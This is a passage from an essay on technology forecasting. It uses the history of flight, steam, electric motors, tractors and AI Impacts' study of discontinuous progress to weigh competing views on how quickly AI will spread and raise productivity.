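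The *New York Times* editorial of 9 October 1903 is also authentic. It appeared two days after a machine built by Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac. As IFLScience quotes it, the unsigned writer supposed that nature might need a thousand years to evolve flight in a bird with rudimentary wings, or ten thousand in a bird with none, and that mathematicians and mechanics might therefore build a flying machine in one to ten million years. The writer was mocking Langley and can't have meant the figure as an estimate, but plainly expected no aeroplane soon. On the day the editorial appeared, Orville Wright noted in his diary that he and his brother had begun assembling their machine. A second editorial, published a week before the Kitty Hawk flights, only urged Langley to stop wasting his time and money.

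One entry is a misquotation. In 1909 Wilbur Wright said that no airship, meaning a powered balloon, would ever fly from New York to Paris, but compilers often change "airship" to "flying machine".

### Builders and commentators

Kelvin, Newcomb and the editorial writer were commenting on a problem that others were trying to solve, and the people working on it all thought flight was possible. Chanute wrote in 1894 that a successful machine was "only dimly foreseen" but could be built. In May 1900 Wilbur told Chanute that he had long been "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man". Langley was the most confident. According to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, his steam-driven model flew in 1896, and he believed he only had to enlarge it to carry a man.

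Langley and Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, were both right that powered flight was close, but they concentrated on power and misjudged what stood in the way. Maxim's four-ton biplane rose a few inches from its rails in 1894 and crashed. Wilbur thought that the car industry would supply a light engine and that control was the unsolved problem. Chanute visited the Wrights' camp in November 1903 and rightly called their machine the most promising attempt yet, but he didn't predict when it would fly.

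The builders' optimism is a weak reason for forecasters to trust them, because it was partly a selection effect. People who think a thing is impossible rarely spend their savings on it. Builders had also been optimistic for a very long time. The English engineer George Cayley sketched an aeroplane with fixed wings and separate propulsion in 1799. Ten years later he wrote that he was "perfectly confident" the art would soon be in ordinary use, at 20 to 100 miles an hour. His prediction was about a century early, but lists of bad predictions leave it out.

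The best forecast of the period that gave a date came from a commentator, the novelist H. G. Wells. In 1901 he wrote that a successful aeroplane would fly long before 2000 and "very probably before 1950". He cited the work of Langley, Lilienthal, Maxim and Chanute, so he had at least looked at what the builders were doing. His range was wide, which fairly reflected how little anyone knew.

The builders were poor at predicting how the aeroplane would be used. Less than two weeks after Kitty Hawk, Chanute told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that aeroplanes would serve for sport but were "not to be thought of as commercial carriers". He argued that doubling every dimension of a machine increases its wing area fourfold and its weight eightfold, so each square foot of wing must hold up twice the load. This is correct, but lift also rises with the square of speed, so the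 larger machine can fly if it goes about 1.4 times as fast. Chanute saw that speed would help but thought it would not help enough. Orville Wright agreed with him about passengers, according to an old press report reprinted as *Aeroplane's Limitations as Seen by an Expert* (2020).

Many people also failed to recognize powered flight after it had arrived. In October 1905, weeks after the Wrights had flown 24 miles, the US Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification declined to act until somebody produced a machine that could fly level and carry an operator. The following February, the Paris edition of the *New York Herald* called the brothers "either fliers or liars". The Wrights were partly responsible for the doubt because they had stopped flying and kept the machine out of sight until 1908. Government spending would have given no warning either. *They Wouldn't Believe* puts the brothers'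 total costs at under $2,000, even if they had paid themselves wages, whereas the atomic bomb cost $2 billion.

### Where the record starts and stops

Powered flight is a weaker example of rapid change when the record runs to the present than when it stops at the first Moon landing, 66 years after Kitty Hawk. Enthusiasts for rapid change often cite that 66-year period.

| Year | Machine | Approximate speed, miles per hour |
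|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Wright Flyer | 30 |
| 1936 | Douglas DC-3 airliner | 200 |
| 1958 | Boeing 707 jet airliner | 570 |
| 1969 | Apollo 11 spacecraft | 24,000 |
| 1976 to 2003 | Concorde supersonic airliner | 1,350 |
| 2026 | Boeing 787 airliner | 560 |

The argument for fast change uses the years up to 1969. In 1903 the best aeroplane stayed up for less than a minute. By 1919 one had crossed the Atlantic without stopping, a jump in distance large enough that researchers have since measured it. Someone who was ten at the time of the first flight could have watched the Moon landing on television at 76. Anyone who predicted during those years that the next two decades would resemble the last two was wrong.

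The argument for stagnation starts in 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. Airliners today fly no faster than the 707 did, and the 68 years since then are slightly longer than the time between Kitty Hawk and the first Moon landing. British Airways and Air France withdrew Concorde in 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. Flying cars, which one early enthusiast expected as "helicars" within a few decades, never became ordinary transport.

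By 1958, halfway through this record, speed had risen 19-fold in 55 years, or about 5.5 percent a year. A forecaster extending that rate for another 55 years could plausibly have projected that airliners would reach almost 11,000 miles an hour by 2013. Neil Armstrong told Congress in September 1969 that people predict too much for the next year and far too little for the next ten. His remark fits passenger speed in the decades before his speech, but not since.

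The Moon landing also relied on a different technology from the aeroplane. A rocket needs neither wings nor air, and the American government paid for Apollo to win a race against the Soviet Union. Without the Moon landing, the fast-change argument still has the 707 but loses its most striking number. The stagnation argument depends just as much on what is measured. Passenger speed stopped rising because drag climbs steeply near the speed of sound and most travellers preferred a cheap seat to a fast one, but the number of airline passengers grew from about 300 million in 1970 to more than four billion a year now.

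How good a forecast looks can depend on when it is checked. In 1919 Albert Cushing Read, a US Navy aviator, said that aeroplanes would soon circle the world at 60,000 feet and 1,000 miles an hour. The *New York Times* objected that a propeller at that height would be spinning in a near vacuum. In 1940 the forecast looked foolish. In 1980 Concorde was cruising faster than that at nearly that height, but today no passenger can buy such a flight.

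The starting date matters as much for the question of when a capability arrives. The aeroplane took 104 years counting from Cayley's design, 12 counting from Otto Lilienthal's first gliders in 1891, and only four counting from Wilbur's first letter to the Smithsonian in 1899. Each of these dates marks serious work on flight. A forecaster therefore can't learn much from flight about how long AI should take without first defending a date for the start of serious work on AI, which the history of flight can't settle.

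Of the five questions a forecaster might ask about a past technology, flight is most useful for answering whether experts see it coming. A listener could learn almost nothing from Wilbur's estimate of "fifty years". If he had said that the published lift tables were wrong, the listener could have asked how long it would take to measure them again, which turned out to be about four months. Forecasters can likewise ask AI researchers who call a capability distant which obstacle they have in mind and what it would take to test it. Forecasters should also discount AI researchers' optimism as they would Cayley's, since people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to work on it.

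Powered flight offers some evidence about diffusion, though less than steam does. More people crossed the Atlantic by sea than by air until the late 1950s. But the aeroplanes of 1910 could not have carried those passengers, so the half-century in between includes both the time needed to improve the machine and the time people needed to adopt it. The case offers very little evidence about growth across a whole economy, because aviation transformed long-distance travel and war while most factories, farms and offices went on working much as before.

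## Steam engines, electric motors and the replacement of horses

Most of the evidence that new technology spreads slowly comes from steam engines, electric motors and farm tractors. Each took decades to displace its predecessor, but for partly different reasons. How closely AI will follow the same pattern depends on which of those reasons apply to it.

### Steam from 1712 to the 1860s

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of a coal mine. It burned about 30 pounds of coal for every horsepower-hour, so it was economical only where coal was very cheap. Its piston moved back and forth, which suited a pump but could not turn a mill directly. Engineers solved these problems one at a time, and in the meantime some factory owners used an engine to pump water uphill to feed a waterwheel.

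| Date | What changed | What it made practical |
|---|---|---|
| 1712 | Newcomen's engine | Pumping mines where coal was cheap |
| 1769 | James Watt patented a separate condenser, which cut coal use by more than half | Pumping where coal was expensive |
| 1780s | Watt's engines turned a wheel smoothly | Driving mills and factories |
| 1804 | High-pressure steam made engines light enough to move themselves | Locomotives, though the first major railway opened only in 1830 |
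| 1840s | The Lancashire boiler made high pressure economical | Coal-saving engines in textile mills |
| 1890s onward | Petrol engines gave the same power at far less weight | Tractors that most farms could use |

Crawford's figure of more than fifty years between the first engine and wide use in factories is, if anything, too short. According to *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003), steam did not match water as a power source in Britain until 1830, 118 years after Newcomen's engine. In 1870, mining and cotton still used almost half of all British steam power. In the United States, steam overtook water only in the 1860s, partly because water power was also getting cheaper.

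Crafts estimated steam's contribution to economic growth with growth accounting, a method that divides a country's growth among its sources. A technology can add to growth because workers have more of it to use, or because it becomes cheaper to supply. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the yearly cost of one horsepower of steam in Britain fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. Britain had about 9.66 million horsepower installed by 1910, so the saving came to about £37.7 million, or 1.84 percent of national income. Spread over forty years, that adds roughly 0.05 percentage points to annual growth.

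When he counted railways and the growing number of engines, Crafts found that steam's contribution to productivity growth was greatest in the third quarter of the nineteenth century. Even then, it was below the 0.68 percentage points a year that computers and telecommunications added in the United States between 1974 and 1990, when economists complained that computers had done nothing for productivity. Drawing on the same research, *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) reports that steam accounted for two-fifths of British labour productivity growth between 1850 and 1870, though total growth was small.

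The length of the lag depends on the starting date. Crafts' working paper puts it at about 80 years after Watt, and the abstract of the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), puts it at about a hundred. Counting from Newcomen makes it roughly 150. Engineers spent most of that time improving the engine. A mill owner who turned down steam in 1790 was often right, because water was cheaper. Steam is therefore mainly evidence of how long it took to improve a weak early machine, and only partly of how long people take to adopt one that is already profitable. Crawford's essay counts both delays together. How long AI takes to improve depends on the pace of research, which the history of steam engines does not help to predict.

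### Why railways raised the number of horses

Crawford quotes an American agricultural census of 1860 that partly credited the railways for an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses". Over the previous decade, the country's track had grown from about 9,000 to 30,000 miles, and the number of horses on farms from 4.3 to 6.2 million. Trains ran only between stations, so wagons had to carry freight to and from them. Cheap freight also made it worthwhile to farm distant land, which was worked with horses. The railways were not the only cause, since farmers were also buying horse-drawn reapers and the population grew by more than a third. Still, the case shows that a machine that does one part of a job can increase demand for the labor that does the rest.

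The decline began more than half a century later, when farmers had a machine that could replace the horse in the field.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms (millions) | Tractors on US farms |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24 | 1,000 |
| 1915 | 26.5 | 25,000 |
| 1920 | 26 | 246,000 |
| 1930 | 19 | 920,000 |
| 1940 | 14.5 | 1.6 million |
| 1950 | 8 | 3.4 million |
| 1960 | 3 | 4.7 million |

The number of horses and mules peaked around the time of the First World War, two centuries after Newcomen's steam engine, and took about 25 years to halve. Early tractors could plough a field and drive a threshing machine, but they could not weed between rows of growing maize without crushing it, so a farmer who bought one still had to feed horses. International Harvester's Farmall, which went on sale in the 1920s, stood high enough to straddle the rows. Even then, many farmers who stopped breeding horses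 kept the ones they had, because a healthy horse in its prime had years of work left.

### Fifth Avenue, 1900 and 1913

People who expect fast change often show two photographs of Fifth Avenue in New York on Easter Sunday. Almost all the vehicles are horse-drawn carriages in the 1900 photograph and cars in the 1913 one. Tony Seba, a speaker on technological disruption, made the pair famous as evidence that a transition can take thirteen years.

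In 1913 the United States as a whole had only about 1.26 million registered motor vehicles for 97 million people, or one for every 77. Its farms had around 25 million horses and mules, and that number was still rising. The Easter Sunday parade on Fifth Avenue showed the richest families in the country's richest city, who were replacing expensive carriages with expensive cars. The picture did not include the horses that hauled coal and beer through New York on weekdays, and a horse-drawn streetcar line ran in the city until 1917.

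The photographs accurately show that the change took thirteen years among the people who could afford cars first, but cars took about three decades to become ordinary across the country. The number of motor vehicles grew from about 8,000 in 1900 to almost 27 million in 1929, one for every four or five Americans. A carriage maker who closed his business after seeing the 1913 photograph would have made a good decision, but a horse breeder in Iowa who did the same would have given up years of good trade.

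### The electric motor

The most influential argument for slow diffusion comes from the economic historian Paul David. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about electricity. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!) gives his figures. Two decades after the light bulb, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery.

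*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), which David relied on, explains how a factory of the time worked. One large steam engine turned iron shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath them. The whole network turned from morning to night, however many machines were in use, and if the engine broke down, the factory stopped.

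At first, factory owners gained little from electricity because they replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Turning the shafts wasted between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power, but fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product. Splitting the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, typically saved 20 to 25 percent of the coal. A 25 percent saving on fuel lowered total costs by at most 0.75 percent.

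The large gains came when engineers put a motor on every machine, an arrangement called unit drive, and removed the shafts. Managers could then place the machines in the order of the work. Cranes could travel overhead where the belts had been, and builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories because the roof no longer carried tons of iron. One engineer reported in 1901 that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of a locomotive works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power.

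An owner could get most of this only by rebuilding. Unit drive also needed motors with five to seven times the total capacity of a shared motor, because each had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to factories that still worked well enough to be worth keeping. A former employee of a shoe factory in Maine told Devine that an electric motor was still turning the old shafts there in 1962.

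| Year | Share of US factory machinery driven by electricity | Factory output per hour (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5 percent | 146 |
| 1909 | 25 percent | 167 |
| 1919 | just over 50 percent | 187 |
| 1929 | nearly 80 percent | 322 |

In the twenty years to 1919, electricity's share of factory power rose from almost nothing to half, while output per hour grew by a little over 1 percent a year. Over the next ten years, output per hour grew by more than 5 percent a year. This surge came about forty years after the first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s. American productivity growth also picked up in the mid-1990s, a few years after David had asked economists to be patient about computers, and this added to his reputation.

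### Later tests of David's account

David and Wright found that electricity was only half of the explanation for the surge. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought more than a million people a year, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Higher wages gave managers a strong reason to reorganise. Electricity had also been expensive until large regional utilities replaced factories' own small generators. If immigration had continued, the surge might have come later or been smaller, so forty years is not a fixed delay for general-purpose technologies.

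Economists also disagree about how much of the growth came from electricity. In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer re-estimated American productivity growth between 1899 and 1941 with better data on more industries. They found that it was lower than earlier estimates, was spread across many sectors, and did not come mainly from a handful of "great inventions". David and Wright agree that the gains of the 1920s were widespread, with 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries speeding up, but they take this as evidence that one technology was affecting all of industry at once. The breadth of the gains cannot settle how much electricity contributed, because a general rise in wages would also have affected every industry.

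The most serious challenge to David's explanation comes from Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020). In *Powering Up Productivity*, they asked whether factories were slow to benefit from electricity because reorganising was hard, as David thought, or because electricity was at first not worth buying in most places. Early power lines could not carry electricity far at a reasonable cost, so factories near a hydroelectric plant had cheap power decades before others did. Some industries also needed far more power than others. If electricity raised productivity, the productivity gap between these industries and others should have widened faster near the plants than elsewhere.

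Electricity raised productivity quickly in industries that used a lot of power and were near a hydroelectric plant. Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries in large American cities from 1890 to 1940, counting a county as near if it was within 70 kilometres of a plant. By 1900, power-intensive industries in the near counties were already pulling ahead. By 1920, an industry near the top of the range for power use had gained about 10 percent in productivity on one near the bottom, over and above any such gain in other counties. The reorganisation that David described also happened, but within about ten years. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, they found the same long lag that others had found.

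Their method compares some industries with others, so it does not measure how much electricity raised productivity nationally. The places near water power might also have prospered for other reasons, although their power-intensive industries showed no advantage before electric motors reached factories. Subject to those limits, the result indicates that factories adapted within a decade where the new power was cheap, and that much of the national delay was a wait for cheap power. AI companies deliver their product over the internet, so a firm's distance from the data centre hardly matters. The electric motor, which people cite as evidence for a slow AI transition, therefore gives some support to a faster one.

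### The case that AI will follow the same pattern

Crawford compares AI in 2024 to Newcomen's engine, which was good for pumping and little else. AI was a good coding assistant and image generator but unsuitable where reliability mattered. Based on this comparison, he expects engineers to solve AI's problems one by one, so that the transition is gradual and uneven. He still expects it to be large, and thinks sustained economic growth above 10 percent a year is possible once it is complete.

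Narayanan and Kapoor also say that calling AI "normal" does not play down its impact, since they call electricity normal too. Their argument relies less on individual cases than Crawford's does and more on the claim that each advance needs feedback from real use.

Second Thoughts sets out Narayanan and Kapoor's main illustration, the contrast between chess and driving. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned within hours to play chess better than any person, because it could play against itself at no risk. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades, because engineers had to try them on real roads and could extend each trial only as far as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect medicine, law and government to resemble driving. In earlier research they listed about fifty uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and found that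 most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also point to a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

This view implies more change than the word "normal" suggests. The essay *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* asks whether Narayanan expects steady progress towards something much like AGI over a few decades. One of Crawford's readers restated his forecast as saying that human work would lose almost all its economic value by the time a newborn niece finished graduate school. Thirty years is slower than AI companies forecast, but steam took five times as long.

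### An employee or a machine

Critics of the slow view say it uses the wrong kind of example. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from "the effects will arrive gradually" to "AI is continuous with past technologies". Effects could arrive gradually at first and then quickly.

Another of Crawford's readers compared advanced AI to an immigrant. An economy takes decades to absorb a new machine, but a well-educated, enterprising immigrant can find useful work in months by looking for openings and learning the job, without anyone redesigning the workplace. An AI that could do the same should spread as fast as companies can hire. In 2024 the reader thought building such an AI would still take a major breakthrough. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but that is still less than finding their own place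 in a company.

The comparison with immigrants supports fast change less than it seems to. One participant in the same discussion doubted that most immigrants integrate so quickly, since a person can live on odd jobs for years without holding a responsible position. Rules often require foreign doctors to repeat years of training before they may treat patients, however good they are. Such rules are the kind of obstacle that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

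A related reply uses the economists' distinction between a complement, which makes a worker more productive, and a substitute, which replaces the worker. Complements spread slowly because people must learn to use them, while substitutes can spread overnight. The commenter had been trying to commission decorative capital letters for a website and expected to spend thousands of dollars and several months on them. When image generators became good enough, he stopped looking for an artist that same evening.

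The tractor was also a substitute, but it took forty years to replace the horse. Farmers could not sell their horses until the tractor could do nearly all of their work, and they also had to find the money to buy one. AI has an advantage on cost, since the website owner bought no machinery, but it is less clear that AI can do nearly all of a job. An AI that does four-fifths of an accountant's work may raise the demand for accountants, as the railways did for horses, until it can do the last fifth.

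The strongest reply is that AI can do the work of its own adoption. Fitting a new technology into a business takes skilled labour, and if AI supplies it, the change happens sooner. How much sooner depends on what else the change has to wait for. Suppose a hospital needs 10,000 hours of engineering to reorganise its records around AI, which would take ten engineers six months, and then 18 months for contracts, approvals and staff agreement, which can't start until the engineering is done. AI that did all the engineering in a day would cut the total from 24 months to about 18. If those 18 months were mostly paperwork that AI could also prepare, the total would fall much further.

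Economists attribute the slow adoption of electric motors mainly to existing factories that were too good to scrap and power that was too expensive. AI labour would have done little about either problem, because neither came from a shortage of engineers' time. Both problems apply less to office work, where a firm can start using AI without pulling down a building. So a forecaster who rejects the claim that AI will install itself can still expect AI to spread faster than the electric motor did.

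### The most eager users

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, makes a different case for rapid adoption. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious institutions, while the most eager users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to adopt a sepsis tool while its doctors type treatment plans into ChatGPT and ask whether they have missed anything. In one study, 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A 2024 survey found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19 to 79 percent in a year. The group attributes this to how easily people can fit a general, somewhat human-like system into their work, much as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

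These surveys show how many people use AI but not how much of their work it changes. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan is in some ways like a factory owner who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. In both cases the new tool helps, but the rest of the workplace runs as before. The AI Futures Project responds that time spent using AI is a poor measure of its importance, because someone could get a national tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. That is true of a few decisions by powerful people, but not of an economy's output, which depends on what millions of people do all day.

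The group's main argument, however, does not depend on AI spreading through the whole economy. In its scenario, the users who matter most are the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. AI companies are skilled at using AI and face little regulation, so none of David's obstacles would slow them, and if AI speeds up their research, the resulting systems could help overcome obstacles elsewhere. Part of this has happened. In 2025 Microsoft's chief executive said that AI was writing 30 percent of the company's code, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Whether research speeds up in proportion depends on how much of it is writing code and how much is waiting for large training runs to finish.

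The dispute is therefore partly about where to look, as with the two photographs. The AI Futures Project studies the equivalent of Fifth Avenue, while Narayanan and Kapoor study the equivalent of the farms. Fifth Avenue was a poor guide to how soon farmers would sell their horses. But the people in its cars couldn't speed up change on the farms, whereas the first users in the AI Futures Project's scenario can speed up change elsewhere.

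### Adoption and productivity in 2026

Parts of both views can be tested against current figures. Measured by number of users, AI has spread much faster than earlier computing technology. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, the economists who ran the survey, repeated it in August 2025 and found about 55 percent. The internet had reached about 30 percent three years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995.

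The pattern is similar worldwide. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), about one person in seven, less than four years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had fewer than 300 million users in 1999, at about the same age.

Narayanan and Kapoor object, with some justification, that such comparisons make AI's spread look faster than it was. A personal computer in the early 1980s cost well over a thousand dollars, while a chatbot is free to anyone who already has a phone. Adoption figures also count somebody who asks a chatbot one question a week the same as a programmer who uses it all day. In the 2024 survey, AI assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that, by intensity of use, it may have spread more slowly than the personal computer. By August 2025 the share of hours had risen to nearly 6 percent,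 so the gap between the share of people using AI and the share of hours it assisted was still wide but narrowing.

The effect on productivity should be small at that level of use. The survey's economists multiplied the share of hours by a gain of about 25 percent, which is typical of experiments that gave AI to only some workers. For 2024 that gave a rise in output per hour of between 0.125 and 0.875 percent. The same calculation with 6 percent of hours gives 1.5 percent, or about half a percentage point a year over the nearly three years since ChatGPT's release. This estimate is rough because it assumes that workers turn the time they save into output and that the experiments are typical of ordinary jobs.

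The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, reported that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 percent higher than a year before. That is about the average since the Second World War and above the roughly 1.5 percent a year of 2007 to 2019. But it is at the low end of the range of the past two years, so growth has not been accelerating as the number of AI users has risen, and AI's popularity has not produced an immediate surge in productivity across the economy.

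The figure supports the slow side less than it seems to. An AI contribution of half a percentage point a year would be close to what steam contributed at its peak, but nobody could detect it in a single reading of 2.1 percent, which also reflects investment, the business cycle and changes in who is working. The figure also doesn't test the AI Futures Project's claim about AI companies, because they employ too few people to move a national average. Fiszbein and colleagues found gains in the cities with cheap power twenty years before the national surge. A forecaster who wants an early sign that AI is spreading faster than electricity did should therefore compare the firms and industries that use AI most heavily with the rest.

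## The AI Impacts search for sudden jumps in technology

Forecasters use the atomic bomb, the aeroplane and the steam engine as examples partly because they are well known. In 2015, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, began collecting examples of past technologies more deliberately to find out how often a technology jumps far ahead of its earlier trend.

Anyone who estimates when transformative AI will arrive from how fast AI is improving and how far it has to go is assuming fairly steady progress. Grace (2015) pointed out that these measurements are much less informative if AI advances in a leap. She noted that some people expect a leap because new algorithms don't require new factories, intelligence may have simple ingredients, and AI might help people write better AI software faster.

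### Turning a jump into years

AI Impacts started with two good examples of sudden jumps, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. It paid the public for more, offering $50 to $500 for each good example until November 2016, and guessed that another as good as nuclear weapons would earn about $500. Hsu (2015), in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, passed the offer on to readers of Discover magazine. The researchers also asked on Facebook and Quora and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* reports about ninety suggestions in total, around fifty of which the group never fully examined.

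For each technology they examined, the researchers chose something to measure and looked for historical data. A new cotton gin, for example, might increase the amount of cotton one worker cleans in a day, lower the cost of cleaning it, or change the number of injuries. They preferred measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and had data that was easy to find. They excluded measures contrived to contain a jump, such as weekly deliveries of seltzer to Grace's street.

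They then expressed each advance in years of earlier progress. Suppose a measure has doubled every 20 years and one new device multiplies it by eight. Eight is three doublings, so the device brings 60 years of progress at the old rate. To get the size of the jump, the researchers subtracted the time since the previous record, so if that record had stood for 15 years, the jump is 45 years. Where a measure had grown by a fixed amount each year, they divided the increase by that amount. A rise from 600 to 800 units, at an earlier rate of two units a year, is 100 years of progress, or a 95-year jump if the last record was five years old.

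AI Impacts counted any jump worth at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and called those worth a hundred years or more large. It called a jump robust if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear enough to put the new point well outside any plausible continuation of it.

How early a technology appears can depend heavily on the curve used for the earlier trend. The steamship Great Eastern, which the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with steady exponential growth in the size of British warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for all ships, it was about 400 years early. But warships had been growing along a steeper curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and on that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who checked the case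 independently, found about 40 years. His *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* uses length instead of weight and counts the years until somebody built a longer ship.

### The ten large jumps

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported ten events that each caused a large and robust jump on at least one measure.

| Year | Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
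|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS Great Eastern | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| 1858 | First Atlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second working Atlantic cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range cannon | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
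| 1919 | First non-stop Atlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7 | Warmest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

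The project's totals look inconsistent because they count different things. Grace's update gives 37 trends (single measures followed over time) at the start and 38 in its summary, and the group's percentages use 38. The ten events in the table are among 63 that caused a jump of ten years or more. Five of the others caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years, and 48 departed from trends too unclear for the departure to be remarkable. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts' main project page, which the group updated until 2020, also gives a total of 88 jumps, counting an event once for every trend it disrupted. The 1919 flight, for example, disrupted the trends for both passengers and military cargo. Of the 88 jumps, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust.

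Several of the ten jumps depended little on new technical ability. Grace suspects that a gun like the Paris Gun had been feasible for some time but that nobody had wanted one, since it was inaccurate, wore out its barrels and served mainly to frighten Parisians. The Great Eastern never filled its holds. After the Egyptians finished their tallest pyramid, about a century after Djoser's, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Jumps like these happen when someone spends far more than anyone had before, and they are a poor guide to when a hard technical problem will be solved.

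Two other jumps were predictable. Aeroplanes became faster and flew farther year by year, but their speed could not affect the Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, sixteen years of improvement entered the record at once, and it jumped to about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Missiles were a more extreme case, because an unpowered warhead has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean. A forecaster could have predicted the 1957 jump by plotting the range of rockets, but not by plotting Atlantic crossing speeds alone.

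### Explosive power per kilogram and per dollar

Over about eleven centuries, the best explosives went from about half the power of TNT by weight to about twice, or roughly two doublings. The plutonium bomb of 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as its own weight of TNT, which is eleven more doublings. Grace first estimated that these would have taken around 6,000 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* later put the jump at about 7,000 years of progress, or more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the earlier trend. The jump was so large because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones.

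The same page compares what each explosive cost.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | 5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | 10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, cost of making one more | 16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, including development | 111,000 |
| Weapons the United States planned in 2013 | 400 |

The first atomic bombs gave no more explosive power for the money than conventional explosives. The cost figures are rough, and those for 1920 cover only the explosive material, without a casing or fuse. Grace (2015) added in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that one aeroplane could deliver an atomic bomb, while the equivalent load of small bombs needed a great many aircraft and crews. The bomb may therefore have been a jump when measured by the cost of destroying a city.

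Grace tested an economic theory against this case. If a project gets a little cheaper every year, people will start it as soon as it is worth doing, so nothing should suddenly become a bargain. The bomb's leap in power came at an enormous price, which seems to fit the theory, but nobody had been waiting for the price to fall, because physicists didn't know until 1939 that a nucleus could split. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* concludes that people discovered the bomb after it was already worth building. The closest parallel in AI would be an idea that would have been worth using on existing computers years before anyone thought of it.

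### The Atlantic telegraph

Before 1858 a message could cross the Atlantic only by ship, which took more than a week. In August of that year Queen Victoria sent a 98-word message to President James Buchanan through a new undersea cable. It took 16 hours to arrive, and his 149-word reply took ten. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) explains that the signals were weak and operators had to confirm and repeat them. An engineer raised the voltage to strengthen them, which destroyed the cable's insulation after only 400 messages. The next working cable came in 1866.

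AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures speed by the time needed to send 140 characters. At the speed of the Queen's message, that is about four hours, which gives the jump of 2,085 years. The jump disappears for messages longer than about 1,400 words, which Grace calculated would have arrived sooner by ship. The measure also leaves out the overland telegraphs that had carried messages for years, so their progress appeared all at once when a cable crossed the ocean.

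Engineers can measure a telecommunications line's capacity by multiplying the amount of information it carries by the distance it covers. On that measure, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate between 1840 and 2015. The group has since noted uncorrected errors on the page but thinks they probably don't affect this conclusion.

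The American businessman Cyrus Field seems to have led all five attempts to lay the cable. He put in his own money, and he kept raising funds and forming new companies when the early failures had left few others enthusiastic. Grace thinks that without him fast communication might have come much later, though the jump would have been about as large. A trend line could not have predicted his effect on the timing.

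### Famous advances that were not jumps

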